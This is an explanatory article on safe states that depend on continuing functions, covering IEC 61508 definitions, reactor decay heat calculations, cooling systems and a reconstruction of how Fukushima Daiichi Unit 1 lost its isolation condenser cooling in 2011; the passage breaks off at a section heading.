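# Decay heat and other safe states that still need active function

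## What a safe state is, and when stopping does not reach one

In safety engineering, a system is in a safe state when the risk of harm from stated hazards is acceptably low. Many machines reach a safe state soon after someone switches them off. When a milling machine loses power, for example, its spindle slows to a stop and stays stopped with nobody attending it. In a nuclear reactor, by contrast, operators can end the chain reaction within seconds by inserting the control rods, but the radioactive fission products in the fuel keep decaying and giving off heat. This decay heat is at first several per cent of the reactor's full thermal power, and the fuel overheats unless something removes the heat.

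The same difference between stopping and reaching a safe state arises wherever someone proposes to stop a function that others rely on. Aviation and the chemical industry have dealt with it for decades. It now also concerns artificial intelligence (AI), because other services depend on some AI systems, and in 2026 legislators proposed bills on shutting AI systems down.

### The definition in IEC 61508

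The standard reference for the term "safe state" is IEC 61508, published by the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It covers safety functions performed by electrical and electronic equipment, including computers. Committees in particular industries build their own standards on it. CENELEC (2007), the European committee for electrical standards, lists IEC 61513, the version for nuclear plants, among these sector implementations.

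Part 4 of IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), the edition in force, defines a safe state as the "state of the EUC when safety is achieved". The EUC, or equipment under control, is the machinery or plant that does the work, whether in a factory, a vehicle or a clinic. Safety means freedom from unacceptable risk, so some risk remains in a safe state. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and how much is tolerable depends on what IEC calls "the current values of society". Two countries could therefore both read the standard correctly and still disagree about whether the same plant is in a safe state.

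IEC's definition of a safe state applies to the equipment under control, which IEC treats as separate from the system that controls it. If the computer regulating a furnace burner crashes, or someone switches it off, the furnace is in a safe state only if the gas has stopped flowing too. An engineer who follows the definition therefore has to check the furnace. *Fault tolerance in machine safety* (2019), a white paper from ZVEI, the German electrical manufacturers' association, words the definition more loosely. It replaces the equipment with a "functional unit", which may be hardware or software, so a controller can be called safe because it is in its defined off condition. The two readings rarely differ in practice for a machine tool, but they do for a reactor and arguably for an AI system that runs something else.

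According to a note below the definition, equipment may have to pass through several intermediate safe states on its way from a hazardous condition to the final one. IEC adds that in some situations "a safe state exists only so long as the EUC is continuously ...", and that this control may be needed briefly or indefinitely. A reactor with its rods inserted and its cooling pumps running fits this description. The idea dates back to at least 1998, when IEC's first edition included the same note in the same words.

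A third edition is being prepared. Voting on its Part 1, IEC's general requirements (2026), closed on 13 November 2026. The scope now includes a clarification on AI as a class of software technology, and IEC's committee draft of Part 4 (2025) adds definitions for that class.

### Functions that remove power and functions that need it

ZVEI reports that factory control systems reach the safe state by removing energy in almost all situations, which it calls the de-energisation principle. The simplest example is safe torque off, which blocks the power that lets a motor produce force. Designers usually arrange the circuit so that the motor can run only while a small current flows through the guard switch. Opening the guard stops this current, and the motor loses its torque. The protection needs no energy to act, so a severed cable or a power cut has the same effect.

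In a fail-safe design, a failure puts the system into a safe state. According to ZVEI, this is possible only if the system has a safe switched-off state. ZVEI rules out the principle where losing energy is itself the hazard, as when a clamp would release a tool.

In 1998 IEC also declined to use the concept of fail-safe, reasoning that it suits fairly simple systems with well-defined failure modes, while the standard had to cover complex ones too. A relay with a return spring can fail in only a few ways, and a designer can check the result of each. A programmable controller can freeze with its outputs switched on or keep running with a wrong value in memory, and nobody can list every way it could fail. IEC dropped the objection in 2010. The standard still does not explicitly build on the concept, but it accepts fail-safe designs that meet its other requirements.

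Other protective functions need energy to act, such as pumping coolant through a reactor core, sounding a smoke alarm, or anti-lock braking in a car. A power cut, whether accidental or deliberate, disables them, possibly when someone needs them. Such functions require a fail-operational design, which keeps performing the needed function after a failure. The nearest term in IEC 61508 is fault tolerance, the ability to continue a required function in the presence of faults or errors. Designers achieve it through duplication, e.g. a second pump on a separate supply, or with batteries and generators.

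Fault tolerance usually has limits. ZVEI's everyday example is the run-flat tyre, which lets a driver reach the nearest workshop after a puncture, below a certain speed and within a certain distance. A fault-tolerant machine therefore needs a way to determine, once a fault is detected, whether it can keep running for a while or must stop immediately. ZVEI observes that factory systems do not commonly include this step. Pilz, a maker of safety controls, considers it outdated to treat removing power as the only reaction to a fault, partly because a hard stop can create new hazards. Pilz staff also helped edit the ZVEI paper, and the manufacturers have a commercial interest in fewer stoppages. The hazard argument holds regardless of that interest, as does ZVEI's argument that unwanted stoppages tempt people to tamper with protective equipment.

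### Passive and active safe states

The note in IEC 61508 separates two situations but does not name them. A *passive safe state* lasts without power, control or supervision, as with the stopped milling machine. An *active safe state* lasts only while some function continues. The shut-down reactor is in an active safe state for as long as its fuel needs forced cooling.

These labels describe a condition in relation to a particular hazard, so both can apply to the same piece of equipment. A claim that something is safe is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which hazard it is safe against, how long it will stay safe, and what its safety depends on. Three ordinary cases show how much the answers can vary.

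On a common type of electric lift, springs press the brake shut, and an electromagnet holds it open while the car travels. If the power supply fails, the magnet releases and the springs hold the car where it is. This is a passive safe state with respect to falling, and it lasts as long as the springs and brake linings are sound. But the passengers are now trapped in a small cabin, which may be hot, and one of them may be ill. The stopped car is safe in this respect for some hours at most, and that depends on an alarm line and someone to answer it.

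Safe torque off lets a motor's shaft coast, so the entanglement hazard remains for some seconds. Once the shaft is at rest, the motor needs no active function to prevent movement, provided it cannot restart automatically. ZVEI requires designers to prevent an automatic restart until someone has repaired the fault, because returning power can set machinery moving unexpectedly. If the motor was holding up a load, removing its torque drops the load, so the design also needs a brake. A drive can block torque electronically without disconnecting the supply, which leaves live terminals inside the cabinet. An operator can then reach past the spindle safely, but an electrician who opens the drive is still at risk of electric shock. Part 1 of the IEC standard expressly excludes electric shock from the control equipment, so even full conformity does not cover that hazard.

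An aircraft in flight cannot be made safe by switching it off. Many airliners use fly-by-wire, in which computers move the control surfaces by electrical signals. If all of those computers stopped, the aircraft would lose the function that keeps it level. Steady flight is an active safe state that depends on control, electricity and thrust, and it can last only as long as the fuel. An airliner that has lost its engines can still glide for some minutes, but somebody has to steer it. The final safe state is on the ground with the engines off, so a crew with a serious fault looks for a runway. The descent and approach are intermediate states of the sort that IEC's note describes.

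### Protection on demand and continuous control

IEC 61508 also separates two modes in which a safety function can operate, which need different measures of reliability. *What Is A Mode Of Operation?*, an IEC explanation reprinted by the automation company Omron, describes both. A function in demand mode, such as the shutdown system of a chemical plant, acts only when something has gone wrong, to move the equipment into a specified state. Until then it has no influence on the equipment. A function in continuous mode, such as the burner control of a furnace or the fly-by-wire system of an aircraft, keeps the equipment within its normal safe state all the time. If a continuous function fails dangerously, a hazard follows unless some other protection prevents it.

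The 2010 edition splits demand mode again, into low and high demand. Intertek's *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026) defines low demand as no more than one demand a year and high demand as more than one. For low demand, engineers measure the average probability that the function fails dangerously when it is needed. For high demand and continuous operation, they measure dangerous failures per hour. Either measure leads to a safety integrity level from 1 to 4, where 4 is the strictest.

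| Safety integrity level | Low demand: probability of dangerous failure when called on | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

The two columns are consistent. A year has 8,760 hours, so 10⁻⁸ failures per hour is roughly 10⁻⁴ per year, the same rate as a function that faces one demand a year and fails with probability 10⁻⁴. The bottom of each scale is the lowest figure anyone may claim for a single safety-related system, which IEC sets at 10⁻⁵ per demand and 10⁻⁹ per hour as the best that complex equipment can achieve at present. The hourly limit corresponds to one dangerous failure in about 114,000 years of operation.

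A worked example brings out the difference. For low demand, Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* gives the rule

PFD = h / d

where PFD is the permitted average probability of failure on demand, h the rate of hazardous events that people will tolerate, and d the rate of demands. Say that the pressure in a tank rises too far once in five years (d = 0.2 per year) and that the operator tolerates one hazardous event in 10,000 years (h = 0.0001 per year). The relief function may then fail once in 2,000 calls, which puts it at level 3. Now take a furnace with the same tolerable rate and a burner control that works continuously, with no other protection behind it. There is no d to divide by. Every dangerous failure of the control starts a hazardous event, so the failures themselves must stay below one in 10,000 years, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ per hour.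 That is level 3 again, but the tank had help from the rarity of its own trouble, and the furnace has none.

An active safe state belongs with the furnace because it lasts only while a function continues, so a failure of that function matters even if nothing else goes wrong. A longer duration also makes failure more likely in a way that it does not for a passive state. If a cooling function has a constant rate of one dangerous failure per million hours, at the strict end of level 1, the chance of at least one such failure is about 0.07 per cent over 30 days and above 8 per cent over ten years. An engineer therefore needs to know how long the state must last to say how reliable the function has to be.

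A function that waits for a demand needs regular testing because it can be broken for months before anyone notices. This is why Intertek advises people to press the test button on a smoke alarm every month. When a continuous function fails, the failure is noticeable much sooner because the hazard begins to develop. The time then left for a repair is the system's coping time, which depends on the equipment and must be calculated separately.

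Real installations combine the two modes. A shut-down reactor needs continuous cooling, while its emergency generators act on demand, starting when the grid fails. For a generator on standby, the relevant measure is the probability that it fails to start. Once running, it is part of the continuous function, and its reliability depends on its hourly failure rate and how many hours the grid stays down. A good record of starting in tests gives little evidence that it will keep running.

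## Why a shut-down reactor still has to be cooled

When operators put out the fire in a coal-fired boiler, only the heat stored in the metal and water remains. A nuclear reactor continues to produce heat through radioactive decay after fission (the splitting of uranium and plutonium nuclei) stops. Most of the world's nuclear plants are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water as coolant. Rochman and colleagues (2024), in a review for the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, put decay at about 7 per cent of the thermal power of a typical light-water reactor during operation. Shutting the reactor down removes the other 93 per cent, which comes from fission.

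### What control rods stop and what they cannot stop

In a running reactor, each fission releases two or three neutrons, and on average one of them splits another nucleus. Control rods contain a material that absorbs neutrons, such as boron. When the rods are inserted, fewer than one neutron per fission causes another fission, so the chain reaction dies out. This takes some minutes because certain fission products emit neutrons late, and these split a few more nuclei. Nichols, Dimitriou and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Fission-product Decay Data for Reactor Applications*, therefore urge caution about the first 200 seconds or so after shutdown, when decay is not the only source of heat.

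The rods have no effect on the nuclei that fission has already produced. A new fission product usually has too many neutrons to be stable. It turns the excess neutrons into protons one at a time, emitting an electron and often gamma rays at each step. The fuel and the metal around it absorb this radiation and warm up. Each step also releases an antineutrino, which leaves the plant without heating anything. Each type of unstable nucleus decays at its own fixed rate, which operators cannot slow.

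Some of the heat comes from nuclei that never split. Most of the fuel is uranium-238, which absorbs neutrons during operation and becomes uranium-239. Uranium-239 has a half-life of 23 minutes and decays to neptunium-239, which has a half-life of 2.4 days. Inserting the rods prevents new uranium-239 from forming, but the existing uranium-239 continues to decay. According to Nichols and colleagues, uranium-239 makes a noteworthy contribution to the heat for up to an hour and neptunium-239 for somewhat less than 12 days. Much later, heavier nuclides such as americium-241 become important.

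The energy released by one fission explains why decay heat starts at 6 or 7 per cent of full power. Each fission yields about 200 million electronvolts (MeV) of usable energy, and roughly 13 MeV of it arrives later, through decay. In a core that has run for months, most fission products decay about as fast as fission produces them, so decay supplies about 13/200, or 6.5 per cent, of the heat. *Modeling Decay Heat with a Simplified Depletion Chain in OpenMC* (Gupta and Forget, 2026) gives an initial decay heat of 180 to 210 MW for a 3,000 MW (thermal) reactor.

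### Why the heat has no single half-life

The decay heat of a reactor core takes longer and longer to halve, unlike the activity of a pure radioactive substance, which halves at a fixed interval. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Decay Heat* (1992), a chapter of a training handbook, nevertheless uses a fixed interval in a worked example. A reactor running at 120 MW shuts down with 8.4 MW of decay heat, which then halves every hour, so only 2 kW would remain after 12 hours. The Way-Wigner approximation, explained below, gives about 650 kW for the same reactor after a year of operation, some 300 times as much. The handbook calls its method rough, but a student who took the example literally would conclude that the cooling pumps could be switched off after 12 hours.

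According to Rochman, well over a thousand nuclides contribute to the core's heat just after shutdown, with half-lives ranging from fractions of a second to many years. An hour later, the nuclides with half-lives of seconds have gone and those with half-lives of years have hardly begun to decay, so most of the heat comes from nuclides with half-lives of very roughly an hour. After a day, most of it comes from nuclides with half-lives nearer a day. The heat therefore takes longer to halve as the time since shutdown increases.

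A rough argument gives a power law for the decay heat. Suppose many fissions happen at once, and equal numbers of their products have half-lives in each factor of ten. The number of decays per second then falls as 1/t, where t is the time since the fissions. The energy per decay also falls, because energetic beta decays tend to be fast, with a half-life that varies roughly as the inverse fifth power of the energy. Nuclides that survive to time t therefore release energy in proportion to t^−0.2 per decay. Multiplying the two factors gives a heat output proportional to t^−1.2.

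Calculations by Gupta and Forget give some support for this picture. They calculated the decay heat of a fuel pin with a full list of more than 3,800 nuclides, and again with a simplified list of 228 that many engineers use for other purposes. The short list gave far too little heat, and they would have had to add hundreds of nuclides to make up the difference. They then sorted the missing nuclides into ten groups, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale of decay rates, and replaced each group with one fictitious nuclide. This recovered most of the missing heat. The largest remaining errors were in the early hours after startup and shutdown, which matter most to safety analysts, and they added a further correction for those hours.

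### The Way-Wigner approximation

A reactor that has run at constant power for T seconds contains the products of fissions of every age. At t seconds after shutdown, the youngest are t seconds old and the oldest t + T. Adding up t^−1.2 over all these ages gives

P/P₀ = 0.0622 [t^−0.2 − (t + T)^−0.2]

where P is the decay heat and P₀ the thermal power before shutdown. The second term in the brackets corrects for the finite running time, since a core that has run only briefly holds few long-lived products.

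Engineers usually name the formula after the physicists Katharine Way and Eugene Wigner, who published a statistical estimate of decay heat in 1948. The attribution is doubtful because, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *Thermal Decay Heat*, neither of the papers usually cited appears to contain the formula, although one lists the radiation rates from which it can be derived.

The coefficient also varies. Hokkaido University's *Borst-Wheeler関数による崩壊熱の予測精度* (2025), a teaching note on the formula's accuracy, uses 0.066 instead of 0.0622 and credits Borst and Wheeler. Argonne attributes such differences to the measured inputs. One day after a fission, its products emit between 2.7 and 3.2 millionths of an MeV per second, depending on the source, and the total energy per fission is 190 to 200 MeV. Putting these ranges into the integral gives coefficients from 0.057 to 0.071. That range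 includes both published values and is too wide for the third digit of 0.0622 to mean much.

The table applies the formula to a reactor of 1,380 MW (thermal), the size of Unit 1 at Fukushima Daiichi, after one year at full power.

| Time after shutdown | Share of full power | Decay heat | Water boiled away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 6.0% | 83 MW | 133 tonnes an hour |
| 1 hour | 1.0% | 14 MW | 22 tonnes an hour |
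| 1 day | 0.44% | 6.1 MW | 9.8 tonnes an hour |
| 1 week | 0.24% | 3.3 MW | 5.2 tonnes an hour |
| 30 days | 0.13% | 1.8 MW | 2.9 tonnes an hour |

The last column assumes water already at 100 °C and atmospheric pressure, where boiling off a kilogram takes 2.26 megajoules. Water that starts at 20 °C also absorbs heat as it warms to boiling, so about 19 tonnes an hour would be enough one hour after shutdown. At about 70 times atmospheric pressure, where a boiling-water reactor normally operates, a kilogram of steam carries off less heat, so the same 14 MW boils away 33 tonnes an hour. Over the whole first day at atmospheric pressure, roughly 320 tonnes boil away.

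The heat falls slowly after the first hours. It drops by a little over half between one hour and one day after shutdown, and by nearly half again by the end of the week. Hokkaido University points out that the curve follows t^−0.2 at first, where t is the time since shutdown, and bends towards the steeper t^−1.2 when t reaches around one fifth of the time the reactor had been running. For a reactor that ran for a year, that is 73 days. A reactor that ran for only one day would reach the bend after about five hours, and a day after shutdown it would produce 0.08 per cent of full power, compared with 0.44 per cent for the reactor that ran for a year.

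### The ANS-5.1 standard and the round figures

For design and licensing, engineers use a more exact method. The usual American reference is the American Nuclear Society's standard ANS-5.1, *Decay Heat Power in Light Water Reactors*. Its 2005 edition, since superseded, includes worked examples. For each of four fissioning isotopes, the standard gives tables and a sum of 23 exponential terms that engineers can combine with the reactor's actual operating history. They calculate the heat from uranium-239 and neptunium-239 separately and add it at the end.

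| Time after shutdown | Way-Wigner, one year of operation | ANS-5.1 example, fission products only | ANS-5.1 example, total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 6.0% | 5.8% | 6.1% |
| 100 seconds | 2.3% | 2.9% | 3.2% |
| 1,000 seconds (17 minutes) | 1.4% | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| 10,000 seconds (2.8 hours) | 0.79% | 0.85% | 0.97% |
| 100,000 seconds (28 hours) | 0.43% | 0.47% | 0.56% |
| 1,000,000 seconds (12 days) | 0.20% | 0.24% | 0.24% |

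The simple formula matches the standard at one second and is about 30 per cent too low after a quarter of an hour. Part of the gap comes from uranium-239 and neptunium-239, which the formula omits, and part from the different operating histories in the two calculations. The rest comes from fitting one power law to a thousand nuclides. Hokkaido University puts the formula's accuracy at about 20 per cent between one second and 12 days, which is roughly right for the fission products alone, at least with the higher coefficient. The thirty-day figure lies outside that time range. At much longer times, formulas of this type overestimate the heat, by about a factor of two after a year according to Argonne's comparison. *Beta-decay studies for applied and basic nuclear physics* (2020) describes the Way-Wigner estimate as good but not precise enough for present safety standards, which seems fair.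 The estimate is adequate for seeing how many megawatts are involved, but not for sizing a pump.

Regulators add a margin. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American plants, long required analysts to calculate decay heat from a 1971 draft of the standard, assume infinite prior operation and multiply the result by 1.2. The NRC staff's *Decay Heat Changes to 50.46 and Appendix K* compares that rule with later methods. At 4,000 seconds, a little over an hour, the rule gave 1.74 per cent of full power, while the best estimates were 1.2 to 1.3 per cent. For the 1,380 MW reactor, the best estimates mean 26 to 29 tonnes of water an hour, compared with 22 in the table. The staff also found that an analyst's choice of inputs, such as the operating time, affected the result more than the uncertainty in the nuclear data did.

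A U.S. Department of Energy handbook for training operators gives higher round figures of about 7 per cent immediately after shutdown, 2 per cent within the first hour and 1 per cent within the first day. The last two would be well above the standard if they were values at one hour and at one day, but the word "within" makes them compatible with it. In the ANS-5.1 example, the heat falls to 2 per cent after about 17 minutes and to 1 per cent in under three hours, so both statements are true but loose, and operators lose nothing by expecting too much heat.

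A review reaffirmed the current edition, the American Nuclear Society's *Decay Heat Power in Light Water Reactors* (2014), in February 2019. ISO (2022), the international standards body, took its decay-heat curves from that edition. The curves for roughly the first day are based on laboratory measurements of fission products. Tests on complete fuel assemblies cover much later times. Rochman collected 1,490 comparisons of calculated with measured heat for assemblies that had cooled for between 2 and 27 years, and found an average ratio of 1.003 with a standard deviation of 6 per cent. This close agreement is reassuring for spent-fuel storage but gives little direct evidence about the first hours after a shutdown.

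### Ways to remove the heat

The U.S. Department of Energy divides the methods of removing decay heat into closed loops, which circulate the same coolant through the core and a heat exchanger, and open systems, which inject fresh water and let the heated water or steam go elsewhere. Operators prefer closed loops because an open system uses up water and leaves contaminated water or steam to deal with. Either kind has to carry the heat out of the plant, to the sea, a river or the air, because a tank in the same building can absorb it only for a limited time.

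Electric pumps cool the reactor in an ordinary shutdown. One set circulates reactor water through a heat exchanger, and a second brings cold water to the other side. These pumps use a lot of alternating current, from the grid or from diesel generators. In a station blackout, when a plant has lost both, the pumps stop. Most of the electric cooling at Fukushima Daiichi stopped this way in 2011.

*Steam-driven pumps* run on the decay heat itself. The American Nuclear Society's *Frequently Asked Questions*, an appendix to its study of the Fukushima accident, describes the two systems found on many boiling-water reactors. In reactor core isolation cooling (RCIC), steam from the reactor turns a small turbine, which drives a pump that returns water to the vessel. It delivers 90 to 180 cubic metres an hour, depending on reactor size, which is more than enough to replace the losses worked out above.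 High-pressure coolant injection (HPCI) works the same way but delivers about seven times the flow. It is mainly meant to replace water lost through a small leak. Both systems draw water first from an outdoor storage tank and then from the suppression pool, a large body of water inside the containment.

Neither pump requires alternating current, but batteries normally power the turbine controls, the valves and the control-room gauges. When the batteries run down, operators can no longer see the water level or adjust the flow. The heat also stays inside the containment, because relief valves send the excess steam into the suppression pool. The first day's heat from a 1,380 MW reactor would warm 3,000 tonnes of water by nearly 60 °C. Operators then have to cool the pool with electric pumps or release steam from the containment.

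*Isolation condensers* cool the reactor without a pump. They are large heat exchangers in the reactor building, above the reactor vessel. Steam from the reactor rises into their tubes, heats the tank of water around them and condenses, and the condensate flows back to the reactor by gravity. The tank water boils, and its steam can escape to the atmosphere, carrying the heat out of the plant. According to the American Nuclear Society, the tank holds enough water for about eight hours, after which someone must refill it.

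The circulation is passive, but it starts only if a normally closed valve on the return line opens when the reactor pressure rises. If the valve is closed and has no power, a full tank of cold water above the core is of no use. An engineer assessing such a system therefore has to check what position each valve takes when it loses power or its control signal, much as with the guard switch on a factory machine.

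Operators can also measure decay heat by briefly stopping all cooling and timing the rise in temperature. The rate of heat production is the mass of coolant times its specific heat times the rate of warming. In the Department of Energy's example, operators of a small plant want to take one of its two heat exchangers out of service three days after shutdown. The plant's 11 tonnes of coolant warm by 0.44 °C an hour, so the decay heat is 4.5 kW. One exchanger can remove only 3.5 kW, so the maintenance has to wait.

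### Passive designs

Newer designs can use gravity, evaporation and natural circulation to remove decay heat for longer without anyone intervening. Touran (2011), a nuclear engineer, mentions large pools of water placed high in advanced light-water reactors, sodium-cooled reactors in which the liquid metal circulates without pumps, and molten-salt reactors whose liquid fuel can drain into a separately cooled tank. The chain reaction stops no faster in these plants than in older ones, and the decay heat follows the same kind of curve.

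Westinghouse, the designer of the AP1000, says its passive systems can cool the shut-down reactor for 72 hours. Water from the reactor circulates naturally through a heat exchanger inside a large tank of water in the containment. The water in the tank eventually boils, and the steam condenses on the inner wall of the steel containment and drains back. Outside, water from a tank on the roof runs down the steel and evaporates into a draught of air. The valves that start the flow through the heat exchanger open when they lose power or compressed air. Some other valves, for use after a pipe break, open with small explosive charges that need battery power to fire.

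After 72 hours, someone has to refill the roof tank. By the Way-Wigner formula, a 3,400 MW reactor such as the AP1000 still produces about 11 MW of heat at that point, enough to boil away 17 tonnes of water an hour. In the terms used earlier, the plant's safe state with respect to overheating fuel is passive for three days and active afterwards. Small pumps can supply the water needed, and the plant keeps extra water and small generators on site for this purpose.

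NuScale, an American developer of small reactors, makes the stronger claim that its reactors can go without operators, electricity or added water indefinitely. Each module sits inside a steel vessel in a shared underground pool. When power fails, valves open and water carries heat from the core to the vessel wall, and the heat then passes into the pool. The pool may boil, but the company estimates that it would take about 30 days to boil down, and by then air can remove the remaining heat. This is plausible, because the formula gives roughly 0.3 MW of heat at that point for a module of 250 MW (thermal).

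The NRC certified the AP1000 design in 2006 and an amended version in 2011, and utilities operate AP1000 reactors in China and the US state of Georgia. The NRC certified a 50 MW (electric) NuScale module in January 2023 and approved a 77 MW version in May 2025, when NuScale had no plant in operation. During the earlier NuScale review, the NRC's advisory committee warned that boiling during long passive cooling can leave some of the reactor water short of the dissolved boron that absorbs neutrons. If that water flowed into the core, it might restart the chain reaction. NuScale changed the design in response. The evidence for both designs' claimed cooling periods consists of calculations and scaled-down experiments, since no plant of either type has had to go that long without help in an accident.

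## How Fukushima Daiichi lost its cooling after shutting down

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake shook the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant on Japan's Pacific coast, and its three running reactors shut down automatically. The control rods went in as designed and stopped the chain reactions, but over the next four days the fuel in all three reactors melted. The accident is therefore a fairly direct test of the claim that a reactor is safe once it shuts down. Several inquiries have reconstructed the accident in great detail, so it also shows how a safe state that depends on active cooling can end.

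### Fifty minutes on diesel power

The earthquake struck at 14:46. Units 1, 2 and 3 were running, Unit 4 had no fuel in its reactor, and Units 5 and 6 were shut down for inspection with fuel still in their cores. The shaking brought down a transmission tower and damaged a substation, which cut the plant off from the grid. The emergency diesel generators started within about a minute, according to the US National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident for Improving Safety* (2014). Cooling was working normally when the tsunami arrived.

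The largest wave, about 15 metres high, reached the buildings at around 15:36 and flooded ground 10 metres above sea level. The plant had 13 emergency generators, ten cooled by seawater and three by air. The Science Council of Japan's *Reflections and Lessons from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2017), the record of a working group and not the Council's official opinion, reports that all ten seawater-cooled generators stopped because water reached them, their pumps or their switchgear. The three air-cooled generators survived, but two could not deliver power because the switchgear they fed was under water, which left only the one at Unit 6 supplying power. This was a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several supposedly separate components at once, so another generator in the same basements would not have helped.

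The table combines the times that the Science Council and the National Research Council give for the three reactors that melted.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of alternating current | 15:37, 11 March | 15:41, 11 March | 15:38, 11 March |
| Loss of battery power | Within minutes | Within minutes | Gradual, from the evening of 12 March |
| End of cooling by installed equipment | About 15:37, 11 March | About 13:25, 14 March | 02:42, 13 March |
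| Water down to the top of the fuel | Between 17:15 and 18:10, 11 March | About 16:20, 14 March | About 04:00, 13 March |
| First water from fire engines | 04:00 or 05:46, 12 March | 19:05, 14 March | 09:25, 13 March |
| Hydrogen explosion | 15:36, 12 March | None | 11:01, 14 March |

The hydrogen formed when the fuel's metal cladding overheated and reacted with steam. Unit 4's building exploded too, at 06:14 on 15 March, probably because hydrogen from Unit 3 had flowed in through the ventilation. At first, radioactive material escaped through venting and the explosions. The plant's owner, TEPCO (Tokyo Electric Power Company), dates a large release from Unit 2 to about 07:20 on 15 March. At 09:00 the radiation level at the main gate peaked at nearly 12 millisieverts an hour, enough to give a person the usual annual limit for the public in about five minutes. The government had ordered people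 out of a 3 km zone on the first evening and a 20 km zone a day later.

Nobody had planned for an outage this long. Since 1977, Japanese reviewers had asked plants to withstand a total loss of AC power for only about 30 minutes. TEPCO's emergency procedures also assumed that the control-room gauges and switches would still work. Operators read the procedures by flashlight and found little they could use.

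### Why Unit 1's condenser valves closed

Unit 1 had two isolation condensers, A and B, which need no pump. Both started automatically at 14:52. They cooled the reactor so fast that operators stopped both at 15:03 and then ran only condenser A, for about two minutes at a time. The operators ended the third of these short runs at 15:34, three minutes before the power failed.

Each condenser has a steam pipe leading out of the reactor and a return pipe leading back, with two motor-driven valves on each pipe. Valves 1A and 4A are inside the containment and run on alternating current. Valves 2A and 3A are outside and run on direct current from the batteries. In standby every valve is open except 3A, which operators use to start and stop the condenser.

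The other valves are there to isolate a broken pipe. These pipes carry reactor steam and water out of the containment at high pressure, so a break outside would release radioactive steam and drain the reactor. *Analysis of the TEPCO Fukushima Daiichi NPS Accident* (2014), by Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority, describes how the protection works. Sensors at a bend in each pipe measure a pressure difference that grows with the flow, and a very high flow indicates a break. A steady direct current runs through the detection circuit. If the sensors detect a break, the current stops, which signals all four of that condenser's valves to close. The tsunami also cut this current, which triggered the same signal.

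The guard switch on a factory machine works on the same principle, but the factory motor stops when it loses power, whereas these valves need power to move. A battery-driven valve takes up to 15 seconds to close and an alternating-current valve up to 20. Whether a valve closed therefore depended on the order in which the electrical panels flooded. It closed if the detection circuit failed while the valve's motor still had power, and stayed where it was if the motor lost power first.

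A recorder that took one reading a minute made its last entry at 15:36:59. Valves 1A, 2A and 4A were open then, and the operators had just closed 3A. Valves 1B and 4B had already lost power, so they probably stayed open. Indicator lamps and a later inspection showed that 2A and 2B had closed after the flood without anyone closing them, so the Nuclear Regulation Authority concluded that loss of power to the detection circuits had triggered the signal to close them. It could not determine what happened to 1A and 4A, which still had power at the last reading.

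The valves had isolated the condenser as if a pipe had broken, but the pipes were almost certainly intact. Japan's parliamentary inquiry had suggested that the earthquake might have caused a small leak, but the regulator found no sign of one in the plant data. Even the largest leak consistent with the containment pressure would have released about 2.3 tonnes of water in ten hours, from a reactor holding some 205 cubic metres.

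### How far the inner valves closed

The best physical evidence is the water level in the condenser tanks. TEPCO's *Evaluation of operating conditions of Isolation Condenser, Unit1* (2011) reports that tank A was 65 per cent full in October 2011, compared with a normal 80 per cent. Its water had reached boiling point only at about the time the tsunami arrived, so nearly all the loss came afterwards. Some steam must still have been entering the condenser, so valves 1A and 4A had not closed completely. Tank B read 85 per cent although nobody had added water, so the gauges were probably reading high. Depending on how the readings are corrected, tank A had lost between a fifth and a quarter of its water, from a supply meant to last about eight hours.

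TEPCO, the National Research Council and the Science Council all infer that the condenser did little cooling after the tsunami. They differ somewhat on how far its valves were open. TEPCO says this is unknown, the National Research Council thinks the valves closed most of the way, and the Science Council says they closed "almost completely". The government's inquiry also found them only slightly open.

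The parliamentary inquiry denied that the fail-safe had held the inner valves shut. It also argued that alternating current could not have outlasted direct current, because the alternating supply charges the direct one. The Nuclear Regulation Authority rejected the second argument, since a flooded direct-current panel delivers no power even if its charger works. It took neither side on the position of the valves. It also could not rule out that hydrogen from the damaged fuel had collected in the condenser tubes and blocked the heat transfer, which would explain weak cooling even with open valves. Someone would have to enter the containment to settle the matter. TEPCO's *Evaluation of the situation of cores and containment vessels* (2022) shows that the company was still working on unsolved questions eleven years after the accident.

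### What the operators did at 18:18 and 18:25

With the control panel dark, the operators at first assumed that the condenser was running. Some battery power returned at about 18:00, and lamps showed that valves 2A and 3A were closed. Valve 2A should have been open, so the operators suspected that an isolation signal had closed all the valves. At 18:18 they opened 2A and 3A in case the inner valves had not shut fully. They heard steam and saw a plume outside the building. They told the emergency centre, where the site superintendent was directing the response, that the condenser was working.

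The steam soon stopped, and at 18:25 the operators closed valve 3A again. According to TEPCO, they thought that the inner valves might be shut or that the tank might have lost its water, and they had no line ready to refill it. The tank still held most of its water. The operators did not tell the emergency centre that they had closed the valve. They reopened it at 21:30, partly because a diesel-driven fire pump could now supply the tank and partly because the valve's lamp was fading and they might not get another chance.

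The emergency centre still believed that Unit 1 had cooling. The operators asked for batteries to open the relief valves, which they needed to lower the pressure before injecting water, but the centre did not act for several hours. At 21:19 a restored gauge showed water 20 centimetres above the fuel, which was probably wrong. The Investigation Committee's *The Damage and Accident Responses at the Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS* explains that such a gauge compares the pressure of the water in the reactor with the pressure of a reference column outside it. If heat boils away part of the reference column, the reading is too high. The reactor building also had a pressure gauge that needed no electricity, but by 21:51 the radiation there was too high for anyone to enter. The superintendent and his staff did not fully understand that the condenser had stopped until about 23:50, eight hours later.

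### Whether the condenser could have saved Unit 1

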